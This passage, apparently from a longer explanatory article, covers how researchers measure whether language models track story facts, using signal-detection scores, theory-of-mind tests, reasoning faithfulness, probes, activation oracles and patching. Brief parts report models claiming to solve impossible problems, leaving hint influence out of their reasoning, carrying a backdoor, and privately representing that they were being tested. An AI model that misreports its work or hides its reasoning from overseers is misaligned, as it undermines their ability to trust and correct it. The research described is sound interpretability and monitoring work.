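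Suppose two models each report errors in 90% of flawed stories. The first also reports errors in 80% of sound stories, and the second in only 10%. If we tested only flawed stories, the two models would look equally good.

Psychologists combine the two rates into a discrimination index, d-prime (d′). Imagine that each story gives the model an impression of how inconsistent it is, and that the model reports an error when this impression is strong enough. Flawed stories give stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap. If the impressions from each kind follow a bell curve of the same width, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

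d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(90%) is 1.28.

- First model: 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44
- Second model: 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56

A model that can't tell stories with errors from stories without them has a d′ of 0, however often it reports errors. A leading question may just make the model more likely to report an error, in which case hits and false alarms both rise while d′ stays the same.

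The difference matters to anyone who uses these models to check stories. If half of all stories are flawed, a report of a flaw from the first model raises the probability that a given story is flawed from 50% to only 53%, while a report from the second raises it to 90%.

### Plot holes in fairy tales

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) introduces a test of this kind called FlawedFictions. It has 207 flawed stories and 207 sound ones, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends, that average about 730 words.

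To make a flawed story, their program divides an existing story into three acts and picks a fact from the first act that is moderately important to the plot. A language model rewrites the whole story as though that fact were false. The program then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. In their example, Dr Watson has a wounded left arm in the first act and a wounded knee later. At least three people checked each resulting story, and the researchers kept it only if most of the checkers agreed the contradiction was real.

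For comparison, nine undergraduates studying English judged 50 of the stories, with three judgments per story. The published results don't include false-alarm rates, but we can calculate them from the hit rate and the precision, which is the share of reported errors that were in flawed stories. With equal numbers of flawed and unflawed stories, the false-alarm rate is the hit rate × (1/precision − 1).

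| Reader | Accuracy | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 64% | 12% | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 83% | 31% | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given two worked examples | 58% | 96% | about 80% | 0.9 |
| o1, medium reasoning effort | 70% | 42% | 2% | 1.9 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 55% | 17% | 7% | 0.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 63% | 57% | 31% | 0.7 |
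| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 99% | 99% | 0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's accuracy at finding errors in stories, but it more often reported errors that weren't there. Ahuja and colleagues found that models often treated a character's bluff as a contradiction, flagged magic in fairy tales as an error, or miscounted the characters who were still alive. People rarely made these mistakes but missed more real errors than Claude did, mostly by overlooking details.

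o1 was less accurate than people, yet its d′ was higher, because it reported an error only when the case was very clear. (The gap in d′ is too small to rely on, since people judged only 50 stories.) More reasoning helped o3-mini a little, but mainly it made the model report more errors of both kinds. Llama reported an error in almost every story, so its 99% hit rate is worthless.

A hit doesn't show that the model found the right error, so the test also asked for the sentences that contradict each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked out at least one correct sentence on each side of the contradiction in 64% of the flawed stories, compared with 48% for people and 32% for o1. All three did so in about three quarters of their hits, while Llama did so in less than a fifth. ChatGPT's answer about Harold might have failed this test, because it cited the prophecy about all life but not the sentence in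 which the world ends.

Some of the unaltered stories also had plot holes. Ahuja and colleagues showed people the errors that models had reported in these stories, and most reviewers agreed with 22% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reports and 23% of o3-mini's. The researchers removed the stories with confirmed errors from the benchmark. A model might also recognise a classic fairy tale as unaltered, and so raise fewer false alarms without checking the plot.

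Longer stories were much harder. On a second set of stories, averaging about 2,700 words each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's d′ fell to about 0.4 and o1's to about 0.8. Any sentence might contradict any other, so the number of possible contradictions grows with at least the square of the number of sentences.

These models are now old, and newer ones can find at least some contradictions across entire novels. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, inserted pairs of contradictory statements into stories of up to about 100,000 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found and correctly categorized 119 of the 120 contradictions, even when the two statements were about 101,000 words apart. A weaker model they had tried earlier found 93% in the shorter stories but only 53% in the longer ones.

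False alarms remained a problem. Wan and Chen also inserted 24 pairs of statements that were consistent with each other, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported 25% of these as the target type of contradiction and 79% as an error of some sort, usually a change of style. The reports of style changes may be fair, since the inserted sentences were out of place. The real contradictions were conspicuous for the same reason, so the near-perfect hit rate may not extend to a subtle slip like Harold's.

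Any study that uses a model to count contradictions needs a similar comparison. Ahuja and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for contradictions in several models' modern retellings of fairy tales. With a second check on each reported error, this method flagged between 27% and 53% of the retellings, depending on which model wrote them, but also 14% of the original tales. The increase over the originals is better evidence of the models' mistakes than the total rate.

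### Mary and the mouldy crisps

A model may answer a question about a story correctly and still fail to use the answer. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions, and each question has two possible answers:

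- Awareness: is Mary likely to know about the mould?
- Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Judgment: she paid for them, so was that reasonable?

Mary can't see inside the can, so she doesn't know about the mould, will probably pay, and acts reasonably when she does.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
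| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4o wasn't guessing when it judged Mary's behaviour. It usually judged her as though she knew about the mould.

This test is the closest to writing a continuation, because a model that continues Mary's story has to decide what she does next without first being asked what she knows. Harold's story may have gone wrong in the same way.

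The awareness scores are less impressive than they look, though. The main character in every SimpleToM story is unaware of the important fact, so a program that always answered no to the first question would score 100%. To measure d′, we would also need stories in which the character knows the fact, for example because the mould is visible through a clear packet.

As with the grape juice story, there may be an excuse for the models' mistakes on the behaviour question. A story that opens with mouldy crisps may lead readers to expect that Mary will find the mould. But Gu and colleagues found that people were more consistent than models across the three questions, so this expectation probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

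Later studies have found similar gaps. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave SimpleToM to three open models. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 99.4% on awareness but 28.9% on behaviour. Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% and 38.5% for a model of the same name and size, so the size of the gap depends on how researchers run the test. When Saxena and colleagues added answered examples to the prompt, Llama's score on behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its score on judgment fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

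*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real conversations, such as counselling sessions. Most of the models could identify what a speaker believed, wanted or felt at least 80% of the time. They were then given a description of the speaker's mental state and had to pick the next part of the conversation from four options. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%.

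This second task was unusually hard because the models couldn't see the earlier conversation. Yadav and colleagues withheld it so that models couldn't choose an option merely because it stayed on topic, and scores rose as the researchers restored it. Someone continuing a story can normally see all of the story so far, so the low scores probably exaggerate the problem. Gemini 3 Pro's result shows that the gap isn't a fixed limit on language models.

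### How a question can create the understanding it measures

Gu and colleagues also tried including the awareness question and the model's own answer in the prompt as a reminder before asking about behaviour or judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o improved too, but scored only 42.2% on judgment. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference.

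A model that has answered a question about a story may have combined facts that it hadn't combined while reading. Information in a typical language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a question that comes after Harold's story can't change the activations already computed for the story. But the model also computes activations for the question's tokens, and there attention heads can combine "all life" with "the world came to an end". Tang and colleagues found that models tend to gather the facts about a box when they reach the question, which suggests that this does happen.

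A correct answer to "Is anyone left alive?" shows that the model can work out from the story whether anyone survived, but not that it had done so before being asked, or would have done so while writing the last paragraph.

To keep the question from influencing the continuation, a researcher can stop the story just after the darkness consumes Harold and make two copies of the conversation. The model writes the ending in one copy and answers the question in the other. If it answers correctly for 95 out of 100 stories but writes survivors into 40 of the endings, it has the same kind of gap as the models that judged Mary unfairly. If it had answered the question before writing each ending, far fewer endings might have had survivors, and the researcher would have measured how well the model writes with a reminder.

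### Reading the reasoning before an ending

A model that reasons in writing may address the question without being asked. Suppose that before it ends Harold's story, it writes, "Everyone is dead, so nobody can remember him." This is strong evidence that it has worked out the implication, because a model that hadn't would be unlikely to write the sentence unprompted. The sentence then becomes part of the input for the ending, so it can act as a reminder.

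*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) uses reasoning in this way for books. One model reasons about the story so far and then writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. Another model writes the chapter from the plan and the information about the story. The paper argues that the reasoning can lead to better chapters.

A model asked to reason step by step can still overlook what a character doesn't know. In one SimpleToM story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying it. Asked to think step by step about what the neighbour will do, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting that the toolbox contains a venomous snake", would probably keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning didn't take into account that the neighbour couldn't see the snake. Results for models trained to reason are mixed. De Haan and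 colleagues found that these models did better than most others on most tests about characters' beliefs, but *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that they did better on one such test and worse on another.

A model may mention a problem in its reasoning and still not act on it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that models can notice that a problem has no solution and still claim to have solved it. A model could likewise write in its reasoning that everyone is dead and then add mourners to the story.

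If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention an implication, this is only weak evidence that the model hasn't taken it into account, because written reasoning can leave out much of the computation behind an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its activations showed that it partly relied on a rough estimate of the total, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

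Some useful reasoning may not need words. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) trained models to find the plot holes in FlawedFictions and to plan chapters of books. They let the models replace parts of their written reasoning with steps that consist only of numbers. The models kept between 69% and 96% of the improvement from ordinary training, while their reasoning became at least 77% shorter. The remaining text left out some of the reasoning the models had done.

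Several recent experiments test for omissions by adding something to the prompt that may sway the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning. In 32.4% they appeared in both the reasoning and the final answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither.

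Reading the reasoning therefore reveals much more than reading the answer alone. The 11.8% is harder to interpret, because Young's keyword search would miss mentions of the hint in other words, and some of the wrong answers may have been ordinary mistakes that the hint didn't cause. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that tests with hints can exaggerate how much the reasoning leaves out.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the problem of implications. The researchers gave 15 open models questions such as whether a county should resettle refugees, along with information about the user's political or ethical leanings. Some prompts stated the user's preference in a summary. Others included only raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. When an answer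 matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it to the user. All 15 models recorded this less often when they had to infer the preference.

When Gema and colleagues asked 11 of the models directly which side the clues in the material pointed to, every one was right more than 80% of the time. If the same pattern holds for fiction, a model's written reasoning will be least complete about a story's implications, which the model also has to infer.

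Changing the prompt is often a better way to find out what influenced a continuation than reading the model's reasoning. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in models, edits the prompt and generates new responses to see which edits make a difference. In one case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" had led a model to turn a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the system changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. They ran most of their experiments without written reasoning, but when they tested reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

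A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work that supports this, and evidence that models sometimes keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A model may need written reasoning to follow a dozen moves between seven boxes, but it could easily finish a two-hundred-word fable without any.

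*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) checks this by putting a mistake into the reasoning and seeing whether it affects what follows. In Harold's case, we could change "Everyone is dead" to "Harold's brother survived on a distant pond" and have the model write the ending from there. If the brother now mourns Harold, the model is using its written reasoning. If the ending is as empty as before, the model may be relying on the story itself, and we can learn little from the reasoning about how it chose the ending.

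## Reading the state of the story from the model's activations

When a model answers a question about a story or writes out its reasoning, it may work out something it hadn't worked out while reading. A researcher with access to the activations can avoid this problem by recording them as the model reads, before it writes anything. If the activations at "the world came to an end" already contain the information that nobody is alive, the researcher may be able to decode it.

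### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, describe the typical procedure: researchers label a set of texts, run a trained model on them, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from the model's activations. For stories like Harold's, there would be four steps:

1. Write 1,000 short stories in which a disaster strikes some animals, and note after every sentence whether any of them are still alive. A program that builds stories from templates can make these notes automatically.
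2. Run the model on each story and record its activations at one layer, at the full stop that ends each sentence.
3. Train the probe on 800 of the stories. A linear probe multiplies each recorded number by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "somebody is alive" if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts these weights until the answers match the notes as often as possible.
4. Test the probe on the other 200 stories.

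The language model's own weights stay the same throughout.

The fourth step is essential because a probe can fit almost any set of labels. A typical model with 13 billion parameters computes 5,120 numbers per token at each layer, so a probe trained on one token from each of the 800 stories has more than six times as many weights as examples. Even if we had chosen the labels by tossing a coin, the probe could almost certainly match all 800, but it would be right on only about half of the other 200 stories.

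### Beakers, chests and keys

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used probes to look for something very similar to a situation model. They define a situation as a complete description of the properties and relations of everything, and an information state as the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. A proposition is true in an information state if it holds in every situation in the set, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise.

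For example, "The only thing in the chest is an old key" makes it true that the chest contains the key and false that it contains an apple, although the sentence doesn't mention apples. We still don't know whether anyone has eaten the apple. Once Harold's world has ended, it is false that his siblings are alive, and unknown whether it was raining at the pond.

Li and colleagues tested two models, BART and T5, in which one part of the network reads the text and another writes the continuation. The texts came from Alchemy, in which people give instructions to drain, pour and mix coloured liquids in a row of beakers, and TextWorld, which generates text adventure games with rooms, chests, doors and keys. The researchers trained the models further on these texts, froze them, and then trained linear probes to decode the final state. In the part that reads the text, information can also flow from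 later tokens to earlier ones, so the activations for the first mention of a beaker can reflect what happens to it afterwards.

| Method | Alchemy: single beakers | Alchemy: all beakers | TextWorld: single items | TextWorld: whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
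| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The figures for single beakers are less impressive when compared with the guess that nothing has changed. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, Kim and Schuster later found that most of the accuracy came from trivial cases. If nobody touches a beaker, its final contents are in the opening description, so a probe can get them right even if the model hasn't followed the story.

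We can estimate how much of the probe's score this criticism leaves unexplained. In Alchemy, 62.7% of the beakers ended as they began. Even if the probe on T5 got all of those right, the other 12.8 percentage points of its score must have come from the 37.3% that had changed, so it was right about at least 34% of them. That minimum isn't impressive, since always guessing a beaker's most common final state is right 32.4% of the time overall.

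The scores for whole states are better evidence. Guessing that nothing had changed never got all the beakers right, so at least one beaker changed in every test. The probe on T5 got them all right 14.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the untrained network, so it must have decoded some real changes. The criticism greatly weakens the result but does not overturn it, and Li and colleagues themselves called the models' representations imperfect.

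T5 seems to have learned most of this ability from ordinary text. When T5 had no extra training on Alchemy, a probe still got 74.1% of single beakers right, though its score for whole states fell to 4.3%.

### Following a football

A probe that reads one list of numbers works only if that list contains the whole answer. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) tried probes with more structure on simple stories about people who pick up, carry and put down objects. Each story has four people, three objects and six rooms. Liu recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, at the end of each sentence. The probes were trained on 2,800 stories and tested on 1,200 others.

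Some of these probes decoded each object's location directly. Others decoded only where each person was and who was holding each object, and then a fixed rule worked out the rest:

- If somebody is holding the object, it is wherever that person is now.
- If nobody is holding it, it is wherever it was after the previous sentence.

Here is how the rule would follow a football:

| Sentence | Mary's location | Holder | Football's location by the rule |
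|---|---|---|---|
| Mary goes to the kitchen. | Kitchen | Nobody | Unknown |
| Mary picks up the football. | Kitchen | Mary | Kitchen |
| Mary goes to the garden. | Garden | Mary | Garden |
| Mary puts down the football. | Garden | Nobody | Garden |
| Mary goes to the hallway. | Hallway | Nobody | Garden |

Mary goes somewhere in both the third and fifth sentences, and neither mentions the football. The football moves with her in the third but stays behind in the fifth. When Liu supplied the correct people and holders, the rule gave the correct location for every object in every test story.

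The rule alone didn't help much. Using the activations from one sentence at a time, a small neural network found people's locations only 50.9% of the time, and the rule can't correct a wrong location for Mary. What helped was tracking changes from one sentence to the next. Liu's decoder considers every possible history of, say, Mary's location, and gives each one a score. Apart from a term for the starting location, the score is

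score = Σ uₜ(yₜ) + Σ [A(yₜ₋₁, yₜ) + Bₜ(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)]

where yₜ is Mary's location after sentence t. The first term, u, measures how well that location fits the activations at the end of the sentence. A is a fixed score for each possible move, which will usually favour staying put. B is a score for the same move that depends on the current sentence, so it can favour a move to the garden after "Mary goes to the garden" and no move after a sentence about somebody else. The decoder then picks the history with the highest total.

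| Decoder | Object locations | Whole stories |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, decoding objects directly | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| People and holders from single sentences, then the rule | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| The same, with fixed scores for moves (A) | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| The same, with scores that depend on the sentence (A and B) | 98.1% | 82.8% |
| A network that reads the whole sequence of activations, then the rule | 99.6% | 92.3% |

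Looking ahead in the story explains very little of this. The decoder with both kinds of score still found 97.3% of object locations when it used only the sentences up to that point.

### Who is tracking the football?

The 98.1% may overstate how well Qwen keeps track of where everything is, because the decoder can work out some locations itself. Suppose the activations after "Mary goes to the garden" carry only the information that Mary has gone to the garden. The decoder already has a record that Mary is holding the football, and the rule puts the football in the garden with her. The decoder would get the football's location right even if Qwen had lost all trace of it.

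Liu tested this possibility with a control. The decoder received the input embeddings of the current sentence instead of activations from the middle of the network. These embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent the sentence's tokens before any layer has processed them, so they contain nothing about earlier sentences. The decoder still found 98.5% of object locations, slightly more than the 98.1% it found from the model's activations. So the decoder could do all the tracking itself, and we can learn almost nothing about Qwen from its high score. Model size also made hardly any difference, since the same decoder scored 98.0% with a version of Qwen that has 0.5 billion parameters. Liu also concludes that accurate decoding doesn't prove that a model maintains the decoded state.

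The 42.0% is more informative, because a linear probe given one sentence's activations can't carry anything over from earlier sentences. This result suggests that the activations at the full stop don't contain a complete list of where things are, at least in a simple form at that layer. The model may still be able to keep track of the football, because attention heads at a later token can bring in information from "Mary picks up the football" if the next word depends on it.

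Tang and colleagues report a similar result for a much larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on its activations for the final token and found no consistent record of what was in all the boxes. This fits their other finding, that models tend to gather the relevant facts when they reach the question. If a model processes Harold's story this way, its activations may not represent the world as empty at any point before the question.

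Liu's results show why a probe's accuracy means little without controls. Four kinds are common, and they rule out different mistakes.

Researchers can keep the probe simple so that it can't work out the answer itself, which is why Li and colleagues chose linear probes. But a simple probe may miss information that the activations hold in a more complex form, as it would with signals from the retina.

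Researchers can also give the same probe a control task, an idea Li and colleagues take from Hewitt and Liang (2019). The labels in a control task have the same structure as the real ones but are unrelated to the property under study. If the probe learns them nearly as well, its success on the real task is due to its own ability to learn. Li and colleagues ran a similar test by decoding each object's state from the activations for a different object. In Alchemy, a probe that used the wrong beaker did barely better than guessing the most common final state, so the information was specific to the right beaker. In TextWorld, using the wrong object reduced T5's score for whole states only from 53.8% to 50.4%. Information about a chest, for example, was available almost as clearly at the word "key".

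Testing a probe on a new type of story shows whether it has learned a quirk of the old type. Liu trained the sequence decoder on stories of about 22 sentences, and it still found 97.3% of object locations in a different set that averaged about 74 sentences. But this kind of test can't show whether the model or the decoder is tracking the objects, because a decoder that does its own tracking can do so in longer stories too.

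The most informative comparison is usually with a baseline that sees only the words, or one that ignores the story. Tang and colleagues used 100 probes, one for each object that could be in a box. A box holds at most three objects, so always predicting "not there" would be right at least 97% of the time. Counting only the objects that the text mentions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With seven full boxes, the text mentions 21 objects, and for any given box, "not there" would still be right for 18 of them.

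With Harold's story, the words themselves are the main difficulty. A probe that distinguishes the end of the world from the end of the pond may only have found the word "world". A better set of stories would combine two facts. Say that the geese fly either to an island or to a hill, and that the darkness then swallows either the island or the hill. The geese survive in two of the four possible stories. No single word goes with survival, and a linear probe that sees only the words can get at most three of the four stories right. If a linear probe on the model's activations gets nearly all of them right, the network must have combined the two facts. (An untrained network also mixes information from different words, so we would need to run the same probe on an untrained copy.)

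### Who lives where

A probe can find the right words in a model's activations without finding the fact they express. In "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", it could detect two names and two jobs but not who does which job. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, developed a method that also recovers the pairings.

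Their texts describe two people, each with a name, a country, a job and a favourite food. One set of linear probes goes through the tokens and picks out the names, countries, jobs and foods. To link them, the method relies on an earlier finding that each of these activations is roughly the sum of two parts:

activation = content + binding

The content part represents the word, such as "Alice" or "Laos". The binding part works like a numbered tag. If Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, the tags for "Alice" and "Laos" match, and so do the tags for "Bob" and "Peru". The method assigns each country, job and food to the name whose tag matches best.

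Feng and colleagues found the tags by studying how the model answers questions. They altered the activations so that the tags no longer distinguished the two people, and the model then did no better than chance at choosing between Laos and Peru when asked where Alice lived. Then they looked for changes to the tags that restored the right answer. This method has a big advantage over Liu's decoder because its final matching step is too simple to derive who goes with what from the grammar of the text, so that information has to come from the model's activations.

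They trained the word probes only on texts made from fixed templates ("Carol lives in Italy"), then tested the method on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations. They scored it with the Jaccard index, the number of facts in both the true list and the decoded list divided by the number in either. If a text has six facts and the method returns six, five of them correct, the index is 5/7, or about 0.71. On the stories and the translations, the method scored within 10% of what they got by asking the model directly.

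They then tried three settings in which the model's answers were unfaithful to the text. In one, the prompt contained instructions meant to mislead the model. In another, the model had a backdoor, meaning it had been trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. The third involved gender bias. In all three, the decoded facts were more faithful to the text than the model's answers were. Feng and colleagues suggest that language models often represent the text correctly but fail to express what they represent.

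This may also explain Harold's last paragraph. In that case, ChatGPT represented that everyone was dead and wrote the usual ending anyway. The three settings are only indirect evidence for this explanation. Each gives the model a particular reason to answer wrongly, so we can't infer from them how often a model has a correct representation when it makes an ordinary mistake. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports a modest effect of this kind for ordinary mistakes. When models wrongly answered questions about pairings in a text, probes still identified the right pairing about 20 percentage points more often than chance, on average across 14 models.

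The texts are also much simpler than Harold's story. They state every fact outright, and nothing in them changes. Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Li and colleagues' method can't produce a proposition that nobody thought to look for. Feng and colleagues' method goes further by building propositions out of parts, but the parts still come from a fixed list. "Nobody is left alive" isn't a pairing of two words in the text, so the method can't return it.

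Other tools don't need a list of facts in advance. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe and improve one of them, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) reports that this kind of readout shows which concepts are present but not how they fit together, even with more complex probes. If the readout for a story were "goose", "darkness" and "dead", we couldn't tell whether the goose had died.

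### Turning activations into sentences

Several newer methods use a second language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences, which could in principle include "nobody is left alive".

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method called LatentQA. Researchers give a model a prompt that controls its behaviour, for example by assigning it a persona, and record its activations. Another model writes questions and answers about the prompt. The researchers then train a decoder, also a language model, to answer the questions from the activations without access to the prompt.

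Activation oracles are decoders of the same type with more varied training. According to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), that training includes classification and predicting the surrounding text. An oracle can be a copy of the model under study with a little extra training. Researchers insert the recorded activations into its input where tokens would go and add a question in plain English. For Harold's story, they could insert the activations from "the world came to an end" and ask whether anyone is alive.

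*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require researchers to ask questions. One model turns an activation into a description, and a second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two together so that the rebuilt activation is as close as possible to the original. A description that leaves out something important should make the activation harder to rebuild.

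These descriptions can contain information that the text only implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recovered traits of users, such as gender or occupation, that a reader could infer from the conversation. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. They corroborated these findings with other methods. These results suggest that the same approach might recover what a story implies.

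The main problem is that the describing model invents things. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) summarises findings that descriptions from natural language autoencoders make some demonstrably false claims about the original text, and that further training doesn't lower the rate. Claims about the general theme are right more often than specific ones, and a claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens is more reliable than one that appears only once. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that decoders trained on questions and answers made up patients' names when describing activations from clinical summaries. Decoders trained with the paper's new method, which rewards them for getting both the gist and the details right, did this far less often.

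This pattern of errors is a problem for us. A description of Harold's story might correctly mention a fable about a brave goose who dies, then add that his flock mourns him, because flocks in such fables usually do. That last detail is the one we care about, and it would come from the same cliché that may have misled ChatGPT.

A correct detail can also be misleading. Suppose an oracle's answer is that nobody is alive. The activations may have contained that fact, or they may have contained only the words "the world came to an end", and the oracle, a capable language model, may have inferred the rest. Liu's decoder has the same problem, but it is more serious here because the oracle can make a much wider range of inferences than a fixed rule about footballs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence that some descriptions draw on the describing model's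 own processing instead of that of the model under study. In one experiment, an autoencoder and an oracle described the same activations, and only a minority of the concepts in their answers overlapped.

We could adapt Liu's control to test for this by giving the oracle activations from the first layer, where the network has had little chance to combine the facts of the story, and then from later layers. If the oracle answers as well from the first layer as from later ones, it is probably making the inference itself.

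Asking the oracle the same question several times is less useful. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a technique that reduces fabrication by sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree. This should remove random details, such as a made-up name, but it won't remove an inference the oracle draws every time.

An oracle can also fail to mention something that the activations represent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates whether activations represent a concept from whether an oracle can put it into words. So if an oracle doesn't mention that Harold's world is empty, that is weak evidence that the model didn't represent it.

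Developers have a practical reason to improve tools of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. A monitor can be useful even if its output is sometimes made up, because people can investigate each alarm by other means. But to find out whether "nobody is left alive" was really in a model's activations, a researcher would also need other evidence, such as a probe with good controls or an experiment that alters the activations.

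## Whether the model uses what it represents

A probe can establish that a model's activations contain a fact about a story, but the model may never use that fact. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) reports an example in the open model Qwen3-32B. When the model reads a list of characters, its activations at each description also carry the previous character's trait. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a probe could read that Alice is tall from the activations at the words about Bob. But when the researchers had the model say whether anyone on the list was tall, altering those activations had almost no effect on the answer, while altering the activations at the words about Alice did affect it.

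Altering the copy at Bob's words did change the answer when the question was who came after Alice. So a model can use information for one task but not for another. For example, it might use the fact that everyone is dead to answer a question about survivors, but not to write the end of Harold's story.

### How activation patching works

Bogdan and Lindsey tested most of this with activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two texts, copies some activations from one run (the source) into the other (the target), and checks whether the target's output changes.

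*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple example. The source text is "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". The target text has "actor" instead of "linguist". If the researcher copies the activations at "linguist" over those at "actor" and the model then answers "linguist", those activations were responsible for the answer. The paper reports that copying activations works at the subject in early layers and at the final word in late ones, so patching each layer separately shows where the information is at that layer.

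This example is also ambiguous, because a patch that turns the target's answer into the source's may have carried over either a fact that the model uses to work out the answer or only the answer itself. To tell these apart, researchers need a pair of texts for which the two would produce different outputs.

### Coffee, beer and tea

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) designed such pairs to find out how models track what characters believe. They mainly studied the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. If the story doesn't say that Bob can see what Carla is doing, the right answer when asked what Bob believes the cup holds is "unknown".

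The researchers proposed that the model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second. The model then finds answers by a process they call a lookback, which has three parts:

- The payload is the information to be retrieved, stored at an earlier word.
- The address is a label stored beside the payload.
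- The pointer is a matching label at the later word where the model needs the payload.

An attention head does the matching. It computes a list of numbers q from the activations at the later word, and a list kₛ from those at each earlier word s. The share of attention that word s receives is

weight(s) = exp(q · kₛ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all the words the head can look at. If the pointer and address match, q · kₛ is large. Say that the scores after dividing by √d are 6 for "coffee" and 1 for "beer". If these were the only two words, "coffee" would get about 99% of the weight, and the head would copy across almost entirely what it found there.

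For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the proposed process is as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Carla" and "cup" carry the labels "second character" and "second container".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activations at "coffee" carry copies of those labels as an address, with the label "second drink" as the payload.
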